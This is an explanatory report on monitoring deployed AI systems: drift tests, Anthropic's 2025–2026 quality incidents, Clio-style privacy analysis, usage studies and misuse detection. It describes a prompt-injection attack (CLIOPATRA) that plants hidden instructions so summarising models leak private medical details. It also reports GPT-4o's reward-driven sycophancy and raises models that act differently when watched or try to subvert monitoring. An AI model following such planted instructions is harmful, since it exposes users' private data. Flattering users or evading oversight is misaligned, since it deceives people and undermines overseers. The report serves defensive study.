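Researchers have recently worked on reducing the number of human labels needed. In prediction-powered inference, an automated grader scores every answer, people check a random sample, and the operator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its overall average. Suppose the grader passes 93 per cent of 20,000 answers, but its pass rate on the sample is four points higher than the caseworkers' own. The corrected estimate is then 89 per cent. If the grader and the caseworkers disagree on one answer in twenty, the caseworkers need to check about 340 answers instead of 560.

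*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to systems in use and aims to detect lasting declines rather than momentary ones. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) focuses on choosing which answers people should check. After an update, the developer wants to know whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed the same within a stated tolerance. The better the grader, the more this choice of answers matters. The developer can conclude that accuracy stayed the same, whereas an ordinary test that fails to detect a decline may have had too few labels.

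Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Rao and colleagues list the lack of tools for systematic comparison as a gap, and note that most published comparisons take place outside live use. Suppose the office tests its current model and a proposed replacement on the same questions. Only the current model is right on 5 per cent of them, and only the replacement is right on 2 per cent. The net loss is again three points, but about 480 questions are enough to detect it, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

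### Testing every week

Now suppose the office runs a weekly test that has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. Staff who have investigated a few false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms. A stricter test, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent each week, would keep the yearly risk below 5 per cent, but the office would then need about 1,360 labels every week instead of 560.

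A sequential test avoids this by carrying evidence from one week to the next. The office starts with a score of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.11/0.08, or 1.375, because a wrong answer is 1.375 times as likely at 89 per cent accuracy as at 92. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.89/0.92, or about 0.967. If accuracy is still 92 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.375 + 0.92 × 0.967 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville.

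Staff can check the score daily or hourly without raising the risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life above 5 per cent. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. They often describe the score as the wealth of a gambler who keeps betting that the system has got worse.

In the simple version, the score shrinks while the system works well. If the office labels 200 answers a week and accuracy falls after six good months, the score will need roughly another six months to recover and reach 20. A CUSUM ("cumulative sum") chart, a tool from factory quality control, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below that. The office loses the lifetime guarantee and instead chooses how often it will accept a false alarm. With the alarm set at about 245, it should get one roughly every five years. The chart would catch a fall to 89 per cent after about 830 labelled answers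 on average, or a little over four weeks. A separate test each week, tuned to give about as few false alarms, would take seven or eight weeks.

These figures depend on the baseline being right. If accuracy was 91 per cent all along, the same chart would raise a false alarm about every seven months. A baseline from 560 labels can easily be off by a percentage point, so the office should label more answers at the start than it does in any later month.

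The office should also keep the original baseline. If it compares each month only with the month before, it will not notice a loss of a quarter of a point a month, which adds up to three points in a year. Workshop attendees asked for longer tracking partly because of such slow declines and partly because some outcomes arrive late. For example, an appeal may show eight months later that the assistant gave a family the wrong advice. To use that result, the office needs a record of which version of the assistant the family talked to.

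### How often to monitor

One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Monitoring can be continuous for measures that need no human verdict, such as response times, error codes and answers in the wrong alphabet, because computers can check them at almost no cost. Accuracy has to be measured with labels, which arrive only as fast as people can produce them, but a sequential test lets staff check the results whenever they like. The office can then decide how long it is willing to let a decline go undetected, instead of choosing between weekly and monthly tests.

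That depends on the harm. If the assistant handles 2,000 questions a week, a fall of three points means 60 more wrong answers a week. At 200 labels a week, about 250 more people would get a wrong answer before the alarm. At 50 labels a week, the alarm would take about 17 weeks and about 1,000 more people would get a wrong answer, unless the office accepted more false alarms. The office can weigh that harm against the caseworkers' hours, which helps it decide more than describing the monitoring as "continuous" does.

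A steady stream of labels reveals a sudden fault slowly, so the office also needs checks triggered by specific events. It should run its fixed questions before and after any change to the model, its instructions, the documents it searches or the benefit rules. These checks produce false alarms too. With 20 changes a year, each tested at the 5 per cent significance level, the office has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. That is a reason to use a stricter test, or to run the test again before reversing an update.

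Changes to the system also complicate the sequential test, because many such tests are valid only for one fixed system. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) addresses this for systems that look up documents before they answer. Its alarm stays valid for the whole deployment, even if the operator checks repeatedly and changes the configuration. It also responds to an excess of actual misses, whereas some earlier methods could raise an alarm over any change in the scores, even a harmless one.

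### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of a failure that its monitoring missed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some answers worse.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could read much longer documents. At first the error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16 per cent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports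 this figure. The routing was "sticky", so if a person's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

The other two bugs appeared in the last week of August. One was a faulty setting on the Google chips that sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could have obvious errors. This bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

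The last bug sometimes made the software drop the most likely candidate for the next piece of text. The software ranks the top candidates before choosing one, but some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could put different candidates first. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut used for the ranking. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. McAllister dates it from 25 August, while Anthropic's running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August.

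Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. It removed the other two faulty changes between 2 and 12 September and replaced the ranking shortcut with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient.

McAllister gives several reasons why the checks missed the bugs. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody could readily connect them with that day's change to the servers.

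The arithmetic above suggests that a better measure of average accuracy would not have helped much in the early weeks. Suppose a system is right 92 per cent of the time, and a bug on some of its servers affects 0.8 per cent of requests and spoils one in ten of the correct answers among them. Overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a point, which would take about 840,000 labelled answers to detect. On the faulty servers alone, accuracy falls from 92 to about 83 per cent, which would take only 70. The operator doesn't know in advance which servers to suspect, but even testing fifty groups of servers, with a stricter threshold for each, would take only about 8,000 labelled answers in total. Anthropic has not published the real error rates, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the difference.

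Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, ran them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and added a test for unexpected characters. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought this missed a simpler remedy and noticed an "apparent absence of unit tests", which check one small piece of code against a known result. His criticism seems fair for the ranking fault, because the highest number in a list can be checked exactly, unlike a model's prose, which varies from run to run. But the bug was erratic, so a test that reliably triggered it would still have been hard to write.

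### A similar failure in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products, mainly Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, to save money, it changed the software to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted the reasoning on every turn instead, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming, and withdrew it four days later.

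Each change had passed the company's checks. The reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, and tests of the whole product. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the staff who tried to reproduce it. Several weeks of testing the instruction on length had shown no sign of harm. Anthropic detected the harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent, about the size of the fall in the benefits office example.

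The remedies of 2025 monitored the servers that run the model, so they could not have caught these faults. The servers worked properly this time, and the faults were in the product built on top. In both years users noticed the decline before it showed up in the company's measurements, and Anthropic said their reports helped it find the causes. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users about the problems.

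Both accounts come from Anthropic, the company whose systems failed. They are unusually detailed, but they don't show that Anthropic has more such failures than its competitors, which may have had similar failures and published less about them.

### Following one request

When an answer is wrong, the operator needs to know which part of the system caused the error. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier, and many of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report trouble finding the faulty component. Engineers usually address this with a trace, a record of one request's path through all the components that handled it.

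Suppose a claimant asks the benefits assistant, "Can I get help with rent if I earn $2,100 a month?" The website gives the request an identification number and sends the number along with it. Every component that works on the request records the number, when it started and finished, which component called it, and some details of what it did. Engineers call each record a span. The search tool's span shows which documents it found. The model's span shows the version of the model and its instructions, and the server it ran on. Software later collects all the spans with the same number and arranges them as a tree.

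The claimant is wrongly told no. The trace shows that the search tool returned last year's income table and that the model copied the figure from it correctly, so a better model would not have fixed the error. Without the trace, the office would have had a wrong answer in one log, a successful search in another, and no way to match them.

Traces break easily, for example when an outside supplier's component doesn't pass on the number. Each span also records its caller, because clocks on different machines disagree slightly and times alone can put events in the wrong order. Systems of several AI agents are even harder to trace, because messages between them take time and nobody can record the state of all of them at the same instant, as Biswas points out in a passage that Rao and colleagues cite. Full traces also take up a lot of storage and contain people's private questions, so an operator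 might keep one in a hundred, plus every trace that ends in an error or a complaint.

Traces also let an operator sort answers by server, model version or set of instructions, then compare these smaller groups to find a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests. The operator has to record those details beforehand. Rerunning the question later is a poor substitute, because answers can vary from run to run and the same error may never recur.

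### Costs and signals outside the answers

Operational monitoring usually covers computing costs. Rao and colleagues, citing Solaiman and colleagues, warn that this leaves out indirect costs such as human labour. Suppose the office switches to a model that saves two cents per conversation but sends two more conversations in every hundred to a caseworker. If each transfer takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time, at $40 an hour, the switch adds about 13 cents of labour per conversation, a net loss of about 11 cents. The computing bill would show only the saving, so the office also has to track the number of transfers and the time caseworkers spend on them.

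Figures of this kind can also give early warning of bad answers, and they need no labels. Anthropic's reasoning bug of March 2026 stopped the system from reusing stored work, and the company believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Tracking how often the system reused stored work might have revealed the fault well before anyone could show that the answers were worse. An operator can watch dozens of such figures, but each one adds false alarms. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false when many monitors run at once.

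### What carries over from testing before release

Workshop attendees asked which measures from pre-deployment evaluation still work in live use. Question sets with known answers still work well, as long as somebody keeps the answers up to date. Response times, rates of failed requests, and automatic checks on the form of an answer, such as whether it is in the right language, also work well. These measures mean the same thing before and after release, so an operator can use the results of the last test before launch as the first baseline.

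The overall accuracy score of 95 per cent in testing is a poor baseline for live conversations, because the public will ask different questions from the testers. The office has to measure a new baseline after launch. The usual significance test doesn't suit monitoring either, since it assumes that the data will be checked only once.

Where a test runs matters as much as what it measures. Anthropic ran regular evaluations in 2025, but not continuously on the systems that served its customers. In 2026 many of its staff used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and the company has since said that more of them will use the exact public version.

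## What can be learned about users and wider effects without invading privacy?

When bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from reading most of the conversations. Users have reason to want such controls. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive.

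Those same conversations are the most direct evidence of how people use a system. Rao and colleagues list the conflict with privacy as a barrier to every kind of monitoring, but it matters most for human factors, where practitioners want to know what users intend, how the system changes their behaviour, and who they are. One workshop attendee said it "changes the stakes" if users turn out to be children or doctors. AI companies have responded by using software to analyse the conversations, so their staff don't need to read them.

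### How Clio works

The best-documented tool is Anthropic's Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It uses a chain of language models to turn raw conversations into descriptions of what large groups of people are doing (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

Suppose the county benefits office ran such a tool on its assistant's conversations, and one claimant had written, "I'm Rosa, I lost my job at the cannery in May, can I get help with rent?" A model reads the conversation and answers a preset question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit anything private. It might answer, "asks whether a recently unemployed person qualifies for rent support". Tamkin and colleagues call such an answer a facet. Software directly computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

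A second program converts each facet into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists, and sorts the lists into groups by a standard method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns every request to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total small:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

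Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for request i, and μ_c(i) is the centre of its group.

The tool then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the facets and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues count even facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff as private. Finally, the tool arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

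Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known, it put 94 per cent in the right category. Real conversations are harder to categorise because some cover several topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that a tenth of conversations on its website do, and the tool gives each conversation only one description.

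Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, including some that are not visible in any single conversation. It once found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together. Privacy protections are weaker for this kind of safety work, because Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

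### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose the benefits assistant wrongly tells 40 wheelchair users that a grant for adapting their homes has ended. If the office's tool hides every group of fewer than 100 users, nobody will see the error, because the tool applies the same rule to a serious harm as to a harmless hobby.

Sampling makes the problem much larger, because analysts usually run these tools on a fraction of the conversations. The table assumes that each affected person has one conversation and that the software correctly puts all of those conversations in one group.

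| People affected | Visible in a full count with a minimum of 100? | Expected number in a 1% sample | Visible in that sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 0 or 1 | No |
| 400 | Yes | 4 | No |
| 4,000 | Yes | 40 | No |
| 20,000 | Yes | 200 | Yes |

In a 1 per cent sample, a harm has to reach about 10,000 people before it is likely to show up. Breaking results down by age or language hides more harms, because each subgroup must also meet the minimum size. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so a harm that affects few people may be included under a description of something else.

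Lower minimums would reveal more harms but also expose more people. Even under the existing rules, readers can infer some withheld results. If a tool reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 medium, anyone can work out that the last one showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count that as a breach unless it identifies a person or a small group, but it plans to raise its minimums substantially for other reasons, which will hide more small groups.

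### Can the summaries leak private facts?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the minimum group size Clio uses to protect users. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker writes a chat that resembles the target's, with hidden instructions telling Clio's models to copy private details into the summary, and submits enough copies to fall one short of the minimum. If the target's chat joins the group, the group reaches the minimum and its summary can reveal the disease. Otherwise, Clio drops the group because it is too small.

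The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases when run on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats as targets. The answers it gave were almost never wrong. It worked on fewer targets when Clio analysed more conversations.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample. If the sample took one conversation in a hundred, the target's chat would have only a 1 per cent chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help to design studies, so they or their acquaintances could know what to plant. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose team had two weeks with the published results and identified nobody. But the audit assumed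 an attacker who works only from published data, so it didn't test an attack using planted chats.

Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead of layers of instructions and filters. The usual one is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the output. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

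M is the procedure that produces the output, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. An operator can meet this condition when publishing a count of affected users by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14, so if the true count were 40, the published count would fall between 26 and 54 about three times in four. The published count would roughly show the harm that a minimum of 100 conceals, but only if someone had chosen to count that harm.

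Differential privacy makes unexpected topics harder to find. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* reports that stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less precise groups, so the summaries covered fewer topics. Tamkin and colleagues had decided against formal privacy guarantees because they are difficult to apply to free text.

### What the usage studies measured

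The largest early study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used language models to classify a sample of conversations by topic and purpose. According to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, and nobody on the research team read a message. To study users' jobs and backgrounds, the team sent approved queries to an outside company that held the data, and received results only for groups of at least 100 users.

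OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study in which users asked for information or advice in about 49 per cent of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 per cent, and expressed feelings or played a role in 11 per cent. More than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. The study estimated the proportions of men and women from users' first names.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages, or about 47 million of the 2.5 billion that users were sending each day by mid-2025. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* presents the percentage as evidence against the "myth" that people use AI as a therapist, even though it represents so many messages. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of those people were in distress, or whether ChatGPT made things better or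 worse.

OpenAI has since released data from 1.8 million conversations between July 2024 and December 2025. It gave every message the same chance of selection, whereas the earlier study chose conversations and then took one message from each. This difference can change the results a lot. If nine conversations about recipes have two messages each and one about a divorce has 82, the divorce makes up 10 per cent of the conversations but 82 per cent of the messages. Counting by message, or better still by time, is more useful for studying concerns about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

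Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies in which outside researchers chose the questions. The studies, by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each covered about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may make users more positive, but positive users may also draw warmer replies.

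These studies leave out a large area of AI use. OpenAI's first study covered only consumer accounts, and Anthropic's pilot excluded its business customers and the developers who build Claude into their own products. Neither study would cover the county's benefits assistant, which a government office runs on a supplier's model. OpenAI also excluded under-18s, one of the groups workshop attendees most wanted to know about.

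Researchers can ask users for their chat histories instead of going through the companies. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions from 300 people who had used their rights under European data protection law to obtain their records. The average of 2,750 interactions per person is enough to follow how someone's use changes over time. Anthropic's pilot studies couldn't do this because they drew separate samples of conversations. Attendees at the NIST workshops had asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Complete histories from a few hundred people are better evidence of that than a million separate conversations, though people who agree to share their histories may not be typical.

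A third approach combines existing datasets. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which draws on seven datasets containing 24,521 conversations with 52 models. It covers far more systems than any company's report, but Anthropic objects that such public datasets lean towards casual use. The limited coverage of company reports and the casual lean of public datasets both seem to be problems to some degree, and only access to several companies' data on the same terms would resolve them.

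### Intent, dependence and rare harms

The reason someone typed a message often has to be guessed from the conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated histories, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier sorted conversations by purpose with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. For whether the user was asking, doing or expressing, kappa fell to 0.55, and to 0.44 in Nigeria. Chatterji and colleagues used the same three categories, so small differences in those shares, especially between countries, deserve little confidence.

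The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". In the pilot, Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because a badly phrased question had probably produced misleading groups of conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude's own. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The 94 per cent accuracy figure applies only to topics, so it doesn't cover these errors. Anthropic advises against using Clio's groups to estimate how common a harm is and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

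*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used such classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives by distorting their view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. It sampled 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025, and an initial screen selected 110,233 (7.35 per cent). The screen only picks out conversations for closer classification, and the classifiers then assess the *potential* for distortion, so this percentage isn't a rate of harm. The transcripts don't show whether anybody left a partner or stopped taking a medicine because of a conversation.

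Rare harms are also difficult to count. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows real dependence, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it flags 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are right. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

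With the numbers above, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1 per cent, which is the correct rate. But if the analyst believes the false alarm rate is 0.8 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the estimate more than triples, to 0.32 per cent. A company that publishes a figure for dependence or distress therefore also needs to publish the classifier's error rates, measured on thousands of ordinary conversations.

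### Feedback forms and telemetry

Operators could also survey users, but one attendee at the NIST workshops predicted that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people would answer them. Suppose the benefits assistant tells 300 claimants that they don't qualify and 700 that they do. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second fill in the form, the office receives 37 forms, 30 of them from people who were told no. The office couldn't tell from the forms whether those 300 answers were right, because a family wrongly told that it doesn't qualify may believe the assistant and rate it well for politeness.

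It would be better to ask a small random sample of users one or two questions and follow up with those who don't reply. This also spares most users the burden of answering. Some questions should wait, because a claimant won't know for weeks whether the advice led to a payment.

Telemetry, the data a system records about its own use, requires no effort from users, and Rao and colleagues list it as underused. The office could count how many people phone a caseworker within a day of using the assistant, or how many open the application form and finish it. It could do this without keeping the text of any conversation, though linking a chat to a phone call still requires some identifier. The counts are also ambiguous, because a conversation that ends after one reply may have gone well, or the claimant may have given up. To find out which, the office would have to ask a few of those claimants.

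### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

Feedback has another weakness when a company uses it to train its model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the signals the company had.

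The model did well on OpenAI's question sets, including most of those that tested behaviour, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The company chose to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' unease.

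The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. During training, OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to win approval, its ratings will improve even when its answers have got worse. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

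OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI responded much faster than Anthropic did to its own bugs later that year, probably because the flattery reached nearly everyone at once and was easy to recognise.

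In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account a few days later, it attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

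OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when trials with users looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The commitment to stop a launch on qualitative evidence addresses the mistake most directly, but it is also the hardest to check from outside because the public doesn't hear about testers' doubts before a release.

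### Many small reports, read together

The GPT-4o complaints spread because they were funny or alarming and almost anyone could reproduce the fault. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that social media had worked as a crude way of adding up reports, and that OpenAI was lucky the fault was of a kind that spread there. They contrast the complaints with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives falling into severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT. Many of those cases had begun before the update. The threads led to no comparable public action, partly because the problem was harder to fix and perhaps partly because readers took the cases as separate personal stories.

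Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel through which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The channel collects ordinary experiences with a single system, whereas AI incident databases mostly collect news events about many systems.

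Their model is the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Early in the Covid-19 campaign, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Only later analysis of the combined reports showed that the extra risk fell on younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaint database, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, it has not led to further enforcement or legislation.

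Suppose the benefits office invites people to report if the assistant told them they didn't qualify and a caseworker later approved them. In a year it receives 60 such reports from 20,000 users, 2,000 of whom write in Spanish. Spanish speakers send 18 of the reports, which is almost four times the rate of everyone else. The office can see this pattern by comparing the reports, since each one alone looks like an isolated mistake.

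The number of reports from a group depends on its size n, the share h who suffer the harm, and the share r of those who report it:

reports = n × h × r

The office knows n but not h or r, so a higher rate of reports could mean more harm or more willingness to complain. Dai and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how much willingness could plausibly differ between groups. If Spanish speakers are at most twice as likely to report, there is still a nearly twofold difference in the rate of harm to explain, and chance would produce 18 or more such reports only about one time in fifty. The method can also miss a harm. If Spanish speakers suffered it four times as often but were a quarter as likely to complain, the two groups would report at the same rate.

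Reporting avoids some of the privacy problem because people choose what to disclose, and a group of 40 doesn't have to be hidden. But if one in ten of the 40 wheelchair users reported, the office would have only four reports and would need someone to notice the connection between them. To calculate a reporting rate, an outside administrator would also need the developer to supply the number of users. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

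### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

Rao and colleagues list the lack of metrics for benefits as a gap, and some harms are equally hard to define. They quote Paeth and colleagues, who ask how a report can capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". Someone who loses a little confidence in their own writing, for example, might never complain.

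The most developed attempt is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2020. It asks organisations to consult users and other people a system affects, choose indicators in areas such as health, work and satisfaction with life, and keep collecting data as they revise the system. It leaves much of the choice of indicators to the organisations. Schiff and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call such assessments "relatively new" and say little is known about how to make them part of an organisation's work.

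Companies usually measure satisfaction because the data is easy to collect. In the ChatGPT study, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, and self-expression had the best ratio of any topic. The ratio for self-expression could mean that people find comfort in those conversations, but a flattering model would also produce it. The Stanford group found that friction with Claude was often productive because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A developer who removed all friction might therefore raise satisfaction but leave people with worse work.

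Even with perfect data, people would disagree about what a system should achieve. The benefits office may want fewer phone calls, claimants want the money the law allows them, and the legislature may care most about preventing wrongful payments. Dai and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should have a continuing say in it, just as citizens can withdraw their consent from a government. Their proposal gives those people a way to object, but it includes no method for weighing their objections against one another or against the interests of people who are content and report nothing.

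Once an organisation has chosen an aim, it can sometimes measure progress without reading any conversations. The benefits office could offer the assistant to a random half of its website's visitors and compare how many in each half complete an application. If the assistant raised completion from 30 to 33 per cent, about 3,800 people in each half would usually be enough to show it, and the office would need only two totals. The comparison would capture effects outside the chat, including those on people who gave up. This kind of experiment is much harder to run for ChatGPT, because hundreds of millions of people already use it and nobody can assign half of them to stop using it.

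## Can monitoring catch misuse and deceptive behaviour?

Totals from an experiment can show whether the benefits assistant helps claimants, but the office can't use them to identify a user who is trying to read somebody else's file. To find that user, it has to pick out a few conversations from a very large number. If the assistant itself behaves well only when it seems to be under observation, the office has a different problem, because the test results will look fine.

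A monitor can look for misuse by comparing users' requests with past abuse. A model that deceives its overseers may give answers that look normal, so researchers also study its written reasoning and whether it can tell a test from real use.

### What NIST lists under security

Rao and colleagues list only one challenge as specific to security monitoring, which is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the system itself. One workshop attendee asked whether a model might be "agentically attempting to subvert the monitoring setup it is under". That worry is reasonable but has little to do with the person trying to read another claimant's file.

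NIST AI 800-4 covers human misuse elsewhere, listing flaw reporting among the challenges shared by all kinds of monitoring and breaches of terms of service under compliance. On terms of service, an attendee said that many organisations don't check whether people have adapted their models to produce child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues also quote Klyman, who found little public information on how developers respond when users break the rules.

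Neither list of gaps and barriers has a separate entry on the rarity of misuse, attackers who change their methods, or how an operator can find out what its monitor misses. A shortage of papers can't explain these omissions, since security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop statements. NIST, NSA and CISA have since addressed the problem of finding what a monitor misses in voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which includes validating the monitors themselves.

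### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, about 10,100 in all, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When π is very small, f matters far more than d. Raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent would catch one more harmful conversation, while cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave staff with about 9,000 fewer harmless ones to review.

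An analyst estimating how common a harm is can correct the total for known error rates. A security team can't rely on that correction, because it has to identify the 99 harmful conversations among those flagged. Reading all of the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations would take about 840 hours at five minutes each.

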